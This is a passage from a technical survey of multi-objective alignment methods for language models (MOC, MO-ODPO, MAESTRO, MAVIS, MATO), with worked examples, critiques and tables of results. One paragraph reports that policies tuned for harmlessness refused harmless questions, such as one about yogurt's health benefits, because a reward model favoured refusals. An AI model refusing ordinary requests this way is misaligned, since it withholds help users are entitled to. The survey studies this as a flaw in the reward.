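Kendall's tau summarizes this test as the share of pairs of weightings in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, which gives a number from −1 to 1. Suppose five equal increases in a weight give rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in one model, and 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.90 in another. Both models have a tau of 1 because tau measures only order, although a user would find the second model's weight nearly useless until the last step.

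### Multi-Objective Control

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, propose Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which trains a conditioned policy with PPO. Its objective combines the usual weighted sum with a penalty for rewards that don't match the weights:

$$\max_\theta\; c_1\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\pi_\theta) \;-\; c_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}],\,\mathbf{w}\big)-\phi\Big).$$

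$\mathbf{J}$ contains one PPO objective per reward, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the weights. The penalty applies only when this difference exceeds $\phi = 0.1$. To bring the rewards to a similar scale, the method subtracts each reward's running mean, divides by twice its standard deviation and adds 1.

One round of training goes like this:

1. For each prompt, the algorithm draws a weighting from a fixed set of 11, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. It writes a marker for each reward, followed by that reward's weight, in front of the prompt.
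2. The policy writes a response, and each reward model scores it.
3. A separate value head (a small output network) for each reward provides the estimates for an advantage $A_k$.
4. The algorithm chooses $c_1$ and $c_2$, which are non-negative and add up to 1, so that the combined update is as short as possible. This is the multiple-gradient descent that GAPO also uses, but calculated from the advantages, which avoids a backward pass through the network for every objective.
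5. PPO updates the policy with the combined advantage and trains the value heads.

While the penalty is active, reward $k$'s advantage has the coefficient $c_1 w_k - c_2(R_k - w_k)$. Suppose a user wants 80% helpfulness and 20% humour, and a response is average on both, so its normalised rewards are 1 and 1. If the two advantages are equally large and uncorrelated across the response, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both 0.5. The coefficients are +0.3 for helpfulness and −0.3 for humour, so the update makes the response less funny. A plain weighted sum would still reward humour, though less than helpfulness. MOC can therefore produce different responses for different weightings partly by making the less important quality worse, which users do not always want.

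The scale also causes a problem, because equal weights of 0.5 set a target one standard deviation below the average on both rewards. Taken literally, the printed formulas give no update to a response with equal, average rewards, since the two parts of the objective point in exactly opposite directions. The proof behind step 4 drops a factor of $1/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, which is never below 1, so the claimed upper bound doesn't follow. The experiments support the method better than the theory does.

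### What MOC achieved

He et al. trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They compared MOC with multi-objective RLHF, Rewarded Soups and RiC, which learns by supervised fine-tuning.

| Method | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Tau, humour and helpfulness | Tau, harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.18 | 10.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
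| RiC | 6.69 | 9.26 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 6.77 | 9.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.10 | 8.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

MOC had the highest hypervolume on both pairs. Multi-objective RLHF covered only five weightings, against 11 for the other methods, which lowers its hypervolume. In principle, a model trained for one weighting should do at least as well on that weighting as a shared model, so a score less than half of MOC's suggests the baseline was also weak for other reasons.

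The perfect tau needs some careful interpretation too. For two objectives, the researchers correlate the weights with the angle of the reward pair, as seen from a reference point at (−2, −2), rather than correlating each weight with its own reward. If a higher weight on humour moves the rewards from 1.0 each to 0.9 for humour and 0.5 for helpfulness, the angle shifts towards humour and the change counts as a success, even though the humour reward fell.

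With three objectives, the measure was the direct correlation (tau) between each weight and its reward. MOC's tau was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.51 for helpfulness and 0.65 for humour, compared with 0.23, 0.34 and 0.43 for RiC. Raising a weight usually raised the corresponding reward, though there were many exceptions.

MOC also kept the right order on four random groups of weightings that weren't in its training set. The training set includes both extremes, so all of these weightings lay between ones used in training.

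An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B shows what each half of the objective contributes:

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum and penalty | 10.91 | 0.96 |
| Weighted sum only | 6.33 | 0.56 |
| Penalty only | 1.87 | 0.02 |

Eleven weightings make 55 pairs, so these values of tau correspond to one, 12 and 27 pairs in the wrong order. In this experiment, writing the weights into the prompt and training on the matching weighted sum did not give reliable control.

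### MO-ODPO: learning from pairs of responses

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MO-ODPO, which trains a conditioned policy without policy gradients or a value model. The method samples a weighting, writes it into the prompt and has the policy generate two responses. Reward models score both, and the response with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the preferred one in an ordinary DPO update.

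Suppose the two responses have the scores of models A and B. With a weight of 0.8 on accuracy, their weighted sums are 0.78 and 0.48, so the policy learns to prefer A. With a weight of 0.2, the sums are 0.42 and 0.72, so it learns to prefer B. Changing the weight between 0.5 and 1 doesn't change which response is labeled as preferred, because DPO uses only the order of the two responses, not the size of the gap. The policy can therefore learn gradual control only from many pairs whose labels switch at different weights.

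Gupta and colleagues trained two small PaLM 2 models on Anthropic's data and on summaries of Reddit posts. MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, RiC and a conditioned policy trained with reinforcement learning. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the responses, MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15 points above the other methods', and its lead was smallest over the reinforcement-learning policy. Gupta and colleagues report no hypervolumes.

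How well the weights controlled the policy depended heavily on which weightings the algorithm sampled. It drew them from a Dirichlet distribution, which covers weights that add up to 1. When the distribution's parameter $\alpha$ is 1, all weightings are equally likely. Lower values favour extreme weightings, and higher values favour balanced ones. On Anthropic's data, a low $\alpha$ produced a policy that was either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, a high $\alpha$ produced nearly the same trade-off at every weighting. The best settings were 1.0 and 0.7, which Gupta and colleagues had to find by experiment.

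Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the wide front with Llama-2-7B, even after four epochs. They trained only small added matrices (LoRA), not the whole network, and they attribute the collapse to their setting. If the starting model's two responses hardly differ in harmlessness, training can't make the model more harmless under any weighting.

### Why random weights can neglect some users

Training a conditioned policy normally maximises the average weighted reward over the sampled weightings, which can favour a policy that performs badly on some of them. Suppose 90% of the sampled weightings are easy and 10% are hard. One policy scores 1.0 on the easy weightings and 0.6 on the hard ones, and another scores 1.2 and 0.4. The second has the higher average, 1.12 against 0.96, but does worse on the hard weightings.

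The conflict arises only if no available policy scores 1.2 on the easy weightings and 0.6 on the hard ones. A network with enough capacity and training could handle each weighting separately, and would then be the best policy under any sampling distribution that includes every weighting.

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, changes the sampling during training. It looks for a policy that does well even under an unfavourable distribution of weights:

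$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\boldsymbol\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha)}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\pi_\theta)\big].$$

The distribution has one parameter $\alpha_k$ per objective, and the average weight on objective $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of all the parameters. Using a distribution spreads training over the worst weighting and those near it. If training used only the single worst weighting, it would shift abruptly whenever that weighting changed.

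Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm draws eight weightings, and the policy writes a response for each.
2. It replaces each raw reward by a smoothed rank within the batch, so that a reward with large numbers doesn't dominate. The weighted sum of these ranks is the response's score $R_j$.
3. It updates the distribution by $\alpha_k \leftarrow \alpha_k\, e^{-\eta g_k}$, where

$$g_k = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}(R_j-b)\,\frac{\partial \log p_{\boldsymbol\alpha}(\mathbf{w}_j)}{\partial \alpha_k},$$

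$b$ is the batch average and $\eta$ is 0.1 for two objectives.

4. It draws weightings for 64 prompts from the new distribution and updates the policy with PPO. A value head per objective gives separate advantages, and the update uses their sum $\sum_k w_k A_k$, based on the raw rewards.

Suppose training starts at $\boldsymbol\alpha = (1, 1)$, where the derivative in step 3 is $1 + \ln w_k$. For simplicity, suppose also that the batch has only two weightings, (0.8, 0.2), which scores 0.4, and (0.2, 0.8), which scores 0.6. Then $g_1$ is −0.069 and $g_2$ is +0.069, so $\alpha_1$ rises to 1.007 and $\alpha_2$ falls to 0.993. The next weightings lean very slightly towards the first objective, because the weighting that favoured it scored lower. If the imbalance persists, these small changes accumulate.

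The method looks for weightings with low scores, which may not have the most room for improvement. In the example of models A and B, the best attainable weighted score is 0.90 for a user who cares only about accuracy and 0.80 for one who cares only about brevity, but 0.60 for one who weights them equally. Even a perfect policy would appear to serve the last user worst. Lee and colleagues found much lower scores near the middle than at the extremes. Comparing each score with the best attainable one would distinguish hard trade-offs from poor training, but finding the best attainable scores requires the separately trained models that the method is meant to replace. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the rank-based update is a heuristic, not an exact gradient of the minimax objective.

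### What the adversarial distribution achieved

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's data, Reddit summaries and BeaverTails. Their baselines included Bone Soups, which averages models trained on mixed rewards, and Panacea, which samples the weights from a fixed distribution and feeds them into small matrices added to every layer. The table shows BeaverTails results averaged over five seeds. The third column gives the weighted reward at the weighting, out of 11, where each method did worst.

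| Method | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Worst weighted reward, harmlessness and helpfulness | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO's lead is several times the variation between seeds. It also had the highest average weighted reward at the requested weightings. Unlike hypervolume, this measure falls when the model produces the wrong trade-off. MAESTRO matched or exceeded multi-objective RLHF, but that comparison rests on plotted fronts. These hypervolumes can't be compared with MOC's because the datasets differ, and Lee and colleagues did not use MOC as a baseline.

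On summaries, MAESTRO and Bone Soups tied at about 1.48 and 1.47. The reward models' scores for summary quality and for faithfulness to the post were almost independent, so there was little conflict to trade off. With another reward model for quality, the rewards contained no trade-off for the weights to control, so MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weighting, and even separately trained models hardly differed.

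The most direct test of the adaptive sampling replaces it with a fixed distribution and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. On Anthropic's data, sampling near the middle was the best of three fixed choices for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. The adaptive version matched or beat all three on both pairs, with a modest advantage on the first pair and a larger one on the second.

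MAESTRO trains on a plain weighted sum, which gave poor control in MOC's ablation. The two set-ups differ in their sampling and starting models, and MAESTRO's prompt also contains a short description of each objective. Removing these descriptions narrowed the range at the extremes. MOC's extra penalty therefore doesn't seem necessary in every set-up, although nobody has tested the two methods under the same conditions.

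Moving along the front isn't always useful. At high harmlessness weights, the policies trained on Anthropic's data refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, because the reward model scored these refusals highly, although a separate reward model penalised them. The weight controlled the reward as intended, but the reward no longer measured harmlessness.

Users may also not know which weights to ask for. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) predicts them from the prompt, using a network trained on the reward scores of responses that people preferred. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) updates such a network together with the language model. In Preference Orchestrator, scores of 1 and 0 from two reward models become target weights of 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1. Adding 1 to all of the second model's scores makes these weights equal,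 even though the differences between that model's scores stay the same.

### Do weighted sums miss parts of the front?

He and colleagues repeat a common objection, that a weighted sum can't find solutions where the Pareto front curves inwards. If a policy may randomise freely, there are no such places. Take two policies with average rewards $\mathbf{J}(\pi_1)$ and $\mathbf{J}(\pi_2)$. For every prompt, use $\pi_1$ for the whole response with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise. Because an average is linear in the probabilities of the responses, the mixture achieves

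$$\mathbf{J}(\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}) = \lambda\,\mathbf{J}(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{J}(\pi_2).$$

Every point on the line between two attainable points is therefore attainable, so the set is convex. The mixture is also an ordinary policy that chooses one token at a time:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(a\mid s_t)=\frac{\lambda\,\pi_1(y_{<t}\mid x)\,\pi_1(a\mid s_t)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_2(y_{<t}\mid x)\,\pi_2(a\mid s_t)}{\lambda\,\pi_1(y_{<t}\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_2(y_{<t}\mid x)} .$$

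If the response so far is curt, the formula gives more weight to whichever policy tends to be curt. Averaging two models' parameters, as Rewarded Soups does, generally gives a different policy from the one this formula defines.

Every Pareto-optimal point of a convex set maximizes the weighted sum for some weighting, but several points can tie, and then the weights can't select among them. This happens in an example from He and colleagues, where an agent has 200 steps to gather wood or catch fish. Each step has an even chance of success, so wood and fish add up to 100 on average and the front is a straight line. Any weight above 0.5 on wood leads to gathering wood alone. At 0.6, for example, gathering only wood earns 60, while an even split earns 50. Weighted sums fail here because the front is flat, not because it curves inward. MOC reaches the points in between because its penalty pushes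 the rewards toward a chosen ratio.

The KL penalty softens these jumps. For a fixed weighting, the best policy in theory is

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y)/\beta},$$

which changes smoothly with the weights. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with the scores of A and B, and the reference model finds them equally likely. At $\beta = 0.2$, the policy chooses A with probability 0.50, 0.62, 0.82 and 0.92 as the weight on accuracy goes through 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At $\beta = 0.02$, it already chooses A 99% of the time at 0.6. A stronger KL penalty makes control more gradual but keeps the policy away from the extremes.

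A single network of limited size can't represent every policy, so it may be able to produce A and B but not their mixture. A policy like the improved model C in the opening example can then stay on the network's own front without having the highest weighted sum under any weighting. Lee and colleagues therefore call convexity an idealisation for any single parameterisation. The objection can apply to real models, even though it fails for the set of all policies.

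A model that receives the weights as input lets the developer use different extreme weightings for different prompts without storing a second model. But the same parameters have to represent a good policy for every weighting, so training on one weighting can make the model worse at another.

### Control with response-level rewards

MOC, MAESTRO and MO-ODPO all use response-level rewards, though the value heads in MOC and MAESTRO can still produce a different advantage for every token. MO-ODPO gives the policy only a preferred and a rejected response. Their results show that one model can follow many weightings, but not whether finer rewards would help it do so more steadily.

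Finer rewards could help a policy that takes the weights as input. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, changing the relevance weight mostly changed where the model stopped adding background information. With a score after each sentence, a conditioned policy would learn directly when another sentence stops being worthwhile for a given weighting. But summed sentence-level rewards grow with the length of the answer, while a response-level reward does not. The same weighting, such as 80% factuality and 20% conciseness, could then mean different trade-offs in short and long answers. Finer rewards also wouldn't remove the problem GDPO's developers found, that a weight has little effect when one objective is much easier to learn than the other.

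To test directly whether finer rewards improve control, researchers could train the same conditioned policy twice with identical total rewards, once giving all rewards at the end of the response and once giving each sentence's reward at its last token. They would then plot each objective's average reward against its own weight. If finer rewards improve control, the second run's curves should rise more evenly, with fewer reversals and a similar range.

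## MAVIS: setting the weights while the text is generated

A policy trained to take the weights as input can follow new weightings, but only of the objectives it was trained on. A developer who wants to add humour to helpfulness and harmlessness has to train it again. *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small value model for each objective. It applies the user's weights only when the model chooses each token, so adding an objective requires only one new value model.

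### A value forecasts, a reward pays

Like PPO's value model, $V_k$ makes a prediction from an unfinished response. It predicts the reward that the finished response will get on objective $k$. A token-level reward scores a single token, and these rewards add up to the total for the response. Each value is already an estimate of that total, so if $V_k$ stays at 0.6 for 100 tokens, the expected reward for the response is about 0.6, not 60.

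In MAVIS, all the rewards are response-level, and only the forecasts are token-level. If an answer starts with "Sorry", for example, an accurate forecast of helpfulness drops because little help usually follows that word, even though nothing is wrong with the word itself.

### Training the value models

Each value model starts as TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, with the same kind of output layer as a reward model. One round of training works as follows:

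1. For each prompt, the current policy writes a tree of responses. In the first round, it usually writes four openings and continues each in two ways, then continues each of those in two ways, and so on for five layers. This gives up to 64 finished responses.
2. The reward model scores the finished responses. Every unfinished response gets the average score of the branches that grow from it.
3. The value model learns to predict these averages, by minimising the squared error.
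4. The value model then guides the language model, and the guided model writes the trees for the next round.

The first round's forecasts can be too pessimistic because they are based on the unguided model. Suppose one opening leads to an excellent answer, worth 3, 10% of the time and to a worthless one otherwise, while another opening always leads to an answer worth 0.5. The averages are 0.3 and 0.5, so the value model prefers the second opening. But a guided model might find the excellent answer 80% of the time, which would raise the first opening's average to 2.4. Further rounds let the value model learn this higher average.

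Carleton and colleagues prove that such rounds never make the policy worse, but the proof assumes exact values and an endless task with discounted rewards. It also assumes that the values include the full KL penalty, whereas the researchers subtracted a much smaller penalty, or none, from the training targets.

### From values to probabilities

To choose the next token, MAVIS multiplies the reference model's probability for each candidate $a$ by an exponential of the weighted values:

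$$\pi(a\mid s_t) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s_t)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,V_k(s_t, a)\Big).$$

$V_k(s_t,a)$ is the forecast after adding $a$ to the text. $\beta$ is again the weight on the KL penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ gives the values more influence over the generated text.

In this example, a user asks how to get rid of a wasp nest, and the reference model is choosing its first word. The values below are invented, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

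| Candidate | Reference probability | Helpfulness value | Harmlessness value | Probability at weights 0.8, 0.2 | Probability at weights 0.2, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Call | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Sorry | 0.20 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the weighted value of "Spray" is $0.8 \times 1.0 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, and its unnormalised score is $0.5\,e^{1.4} = 2.03$. The scores of "Call" and "Sorry" are 1.00 and 0.13. Dividing each score by the total of 3.16 gives the probabilities. Swapping the weights makes "Call" the most likely word, because it does reasonably well on both objectives.

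Adding the values is only an approximation. After several rounds, each value model predicts the score on its own objective if the rest of the response is chosen to maximize that objective. Suppose an opening has two possible endings, one scoring 2 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness and the other the reverse. Both value models may predict nearly 2, so with weights of one half the weighted sum is nearly 2, but either ending has a weighted score of only 1. An opening that always leads to 1.5 on both objectives would be better, but its weighted sum is lower. Values for a single fixed policy don't have this problem, because averages under the same policy add up exactly.

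### Only the 40 most probable tokens

Scoring every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands would be far too slow, so MAVIS scores only the 40 tokens with the highest probability under the reference model and gives all others a probability of zero.

This also protects against errors in the values. The value models' training data rarely includes text that continues with a very improbable token, and the exponential magnifies the models' errors. At $\beta = 0.1$, which is typical of the experiments, overestimating a token's value by 1 multiplies its score by about 22,000. A nonsensical token with a reference probability of 0.0001 would then score higher than a sensible one with a probability of 0.5.

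When every good continuation lies outside the top 40, the limit excludes them all, however high their values. Carleton and colleagues also found that a smaller limit sometimes raised the average reward but moved the policy much further from the reference model.

### What MAVIS achieved

The main experiments used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The objectives were helpfulness, harmlessness and humour on Anthropic's dialogue data, and quality and faithfulness for summaries of Reddit posts. The table compares guidance towards one objective with a model trained on that objective using PPO. Each cell gives the average reward, with the KL divergence from the reference model in brackets.

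| Objective | 7B, MAVIS | 7B, PPO | 13B, MAVIS | 13B, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.31 (18.6) | 2.10 (17.8) | 2.54 (24.1) | 2.45 (24.2) |
| Harmlessness | 2.66 (4.7) | 2.46 (4.2) | 2.77 (11.3) | 2.76 (11.4) |
| Humour | 2.38 (3.8) | 2.36 (10.4) | 2.47 (9.2) | 2.48 (12.1) |
| Summary quality | 1.75 (9.7) | 1.59 (7.9) | 1.63 (10.6) | 1.56 (10.2) |
| Faithfulness | −0.35 (2.3) | −0.54 (3.9) | −0.30 (3.1) | −0.27 (5.7) |

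MAVIS had the higher reward in eight of ten cases. However, Carleton and colleagues kept adding rounds of value training until the guided model beat the baselines' average reward on the test prompts, at a similar or lower KL divergence. The table therefore shows that small value models can reach PPO's level, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

With two objectives, MAVIS had a better Pareto front than Rewarded Soups and MOD, which trains one model per objective and combines their predictions for each token. On the 7-billion-parameter model, MAVIS matched or exceeded the front of models trained separately for each weighting. MO-ODPO matched or exceeded the MAVIS front at some points, but its responses changed much less when the weights changed, as in Lee and colleagues' test.

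To control the output, the researchers changed the weights and, for many weightings, also adjusted $\beta$. For harmlessness and humour on the smaller model, they lowered $1/\beta$ from 13 to 8 as they raised the weight on harmlessness from 0.2 to 0.8. A user who changed only the weights might get a less even range of responses.

A Qwen model also judged responses to 100 prompts, with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. It preferred MAVIS to MOD and Rewarded Soups in 56.5% to 67.5% of comparisons. Against MO-ODPO, MAVIS won 62% of comparisons on the larger model but only 35.5% on the smaller one. Against PARM, which guides generation with one reward model that takes the weights as input, MAVIS won 52%, too small a lead to be conclusive with so few prompts. MAVIS had clearly higher reward scores than PARM at both extremes of the weighting, but the judge did not clearly prefer it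 at equal weights.

### The cost of forecasting at every token

For the two summary objectives on the 13-billion-parameter model, collecting data and training the value models took about 19.3 GPU-hours, compared with just under 17 for PPO. MAVIS therefore doesn't save training time with only two objectives. Its advantage is that the same value models work for every weighting.

Generation takes more computation. According to *Merge and Guide*, scoring the top $k$ candidates with a reward model adds nearly $k$ times the computation. MAVIS uses small value models to limit this, but two of them scoring 40 candidates each still do about 12 times as much arithmetic per token as a 7-billion-parameter language model. The delay is proportionally smaller because a graphics processor can score the candidates in parallel.

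Carleton and colleagues also trained a single model with three outputs to imitate the three dialogue value models. It was less accurate, but its weighted reward was still higher than that of Rewarded Soups at five of six weightings.

### MATO: weights that change during a response

With MAVIS, the weights stay the same throughout a response, even if one objective falls behind. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) changes them at every token, without training any reward or value models. Instead, the user describes each objective in words, such as "use concise language", and the language model predicts the next token with and without that description. The token's reward is a constant times the log ratio of the two probabilities, much like the reward in RTO.

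This is a token-level reward, and MATO adds it up over the text so far to get a running total $\hat R_k$ for each objective. It then chooses the weights that minimise the weighted sum of these totals, plus a penalty of $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the user's weights $w_k^{\mathrm{user}}$. The solution is

$$w_k = \frac{w_k^{\mathrm{user}}\, e^{-\hat R_k/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j^{\mathrm{user}}\, e^{-\hat R_j/\tau}} .$$

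Suppose a user wants expertise and accessibility equally, and a half-written answer has totals of 2 for expertise and 1 for accessibility. At $\tau = 1$, the weights become 0.27 for expertise and 0.73 for accessibility. At $\tau = 5$, they only move to 0.45 and 0.55.

The new weights determine how much each description influences the next token. MATO also includes a prompt with all the descriptions and the user's original weights, which keeps the text coherent. It then adjusts the probabilities in 80 small steps that increase their difference from the probabilities the model gives without any descriptions.

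The penalty discourages large departures from the user's weights but does not limit them. The totals can keep growing with the response while $\tau$ stays fixed, and at $\tau = 1$, a gap of 5 between them turns equal weights into 0.007 and 0.993. The rule also counteracts an uneven choice of weights. If the user chooses 0.8 and 0.2, the preferred objective's total should grow faster, but at the same $\tau$, the weights become equal once that total leads by 1.39. If equal weights make both totals grow at the same rate, the lead stays fixed and the user's choice has no further effect.

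### What MATO gained

Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 questions, each with four preferences of equal weight. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference. The table gives the average score and, after the slash, the score on each answer's lowest-scoring preference. OPAD, an earlier method, treats all the preferences as a single instruction.

| Model | Preferences in the prompt only | OPAD | MATO |
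|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.78 / 1.64 | 2.97 / 1.80 | 2.99 / 1.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.07 / 2.00 | 2.99 / 1.88 | 3.23 / 2.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.19 / 3.23 | 4.28 / 3.39 | 4.30 / 3.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.97 / 2.96 | 4.03 / 3.10 | 4.08 / 3.22 |

MATO was ahead on all four models, but on three of them it beat OPAD's average by only 0.02 to 0.05. Its lead grew with the number of preferences. With two preferences, both methods averaged 4.33, and with ten, MATO led 3.15 to 2.99.

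Keeping the user's weights fixed lowered the smallest model's average score from 2.99 to 2.88 and its worst score from 1.87 to 1.80. Luo and colleagues say they ran this test on a subset of the questions, but their figures for the full method are the same as those for the whole set, so the scores being compared may come from different sets of questions.

How MATO adds up the rewards matters about as much. In a test on 100 questions, replacing the running total with an average that gives more weight to recent tokens raised the average score from 2.76 to 2.88. A plain total still includes early imbalances that later text may have corrected.

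The rewards are only rough guides. They ranked the objectives in the same order as an independent language-model judge about 70% of the time. A preference that affects few words may also accumulate reward slowly, and so look neglected even when the answer already satisfies it.

Luo and colleagues also varied the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2. Models trained on the two rewards responded smoothly to the weights but had lower rewards overall. Putting the weights in the prompt gave high rewards but uneven control. MATO had high rewards and a better spread than the other training-free methods.

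### When to steer and when to train

Steering during generation suits objectives that change often or that only a few people will ask for. It also suits developers who can read a model's token probabilities but can't retrain it. However, it makes every token slower to generate. In Luo and colleagues' tests, MATO needed 0.16 seconds per token with two objectives, and a trained RiC model needed 0.05. RiC took 3.4 hours to train. On the same hardware, with one request at a time, MATO's extra generation time equals that training time after about 110,000 tokens, or some 370 answers of 300 tokens. Training separate models for each weighting took 144 hours, which MATO's extra generation time equals after about 4.7 million tokens.

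Long responses are another reason to prefer training, because small errors in the values can build up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model that should choose between the letters a and b with equal probability. If the values overrate every text that ends in a by 10%, the model picks a 52.4% of the time. Over 10 letters, the expected surplus of a's is only 0.15 standard deviations, but over 1,000 letters it is 1.5, and the text is recognisably wrong. The errors don't build up this way if the values are consistent with one another, meaning they would be exactly right for some slightly different final reward.

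A delay in the value model can do even more harm. If the model registers the effect of each token one token late, all candidate tokens get the same value, and the guided model writes just as it would without guidance. Unlike MAVIS, the method Rohatgi and colleagues propose lets the model delete tokens and try again, so a late value estimate is still useful. They prove that, for a broad class of value errors, this stops the damage from growing with the length of the text.

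MAVIS's repeated rounds correct some errors, because the value models learn from text that the guided model generated. But each value model trains on text generated for its own objective. At a mixed weighting, it scores text that neither its own policy nor the reference model would usually generate, and no later reward corrects its mistakes. PPO training on the same weighting would keep comparing its value model's estimates with the rewards that the policy's own responses receive.
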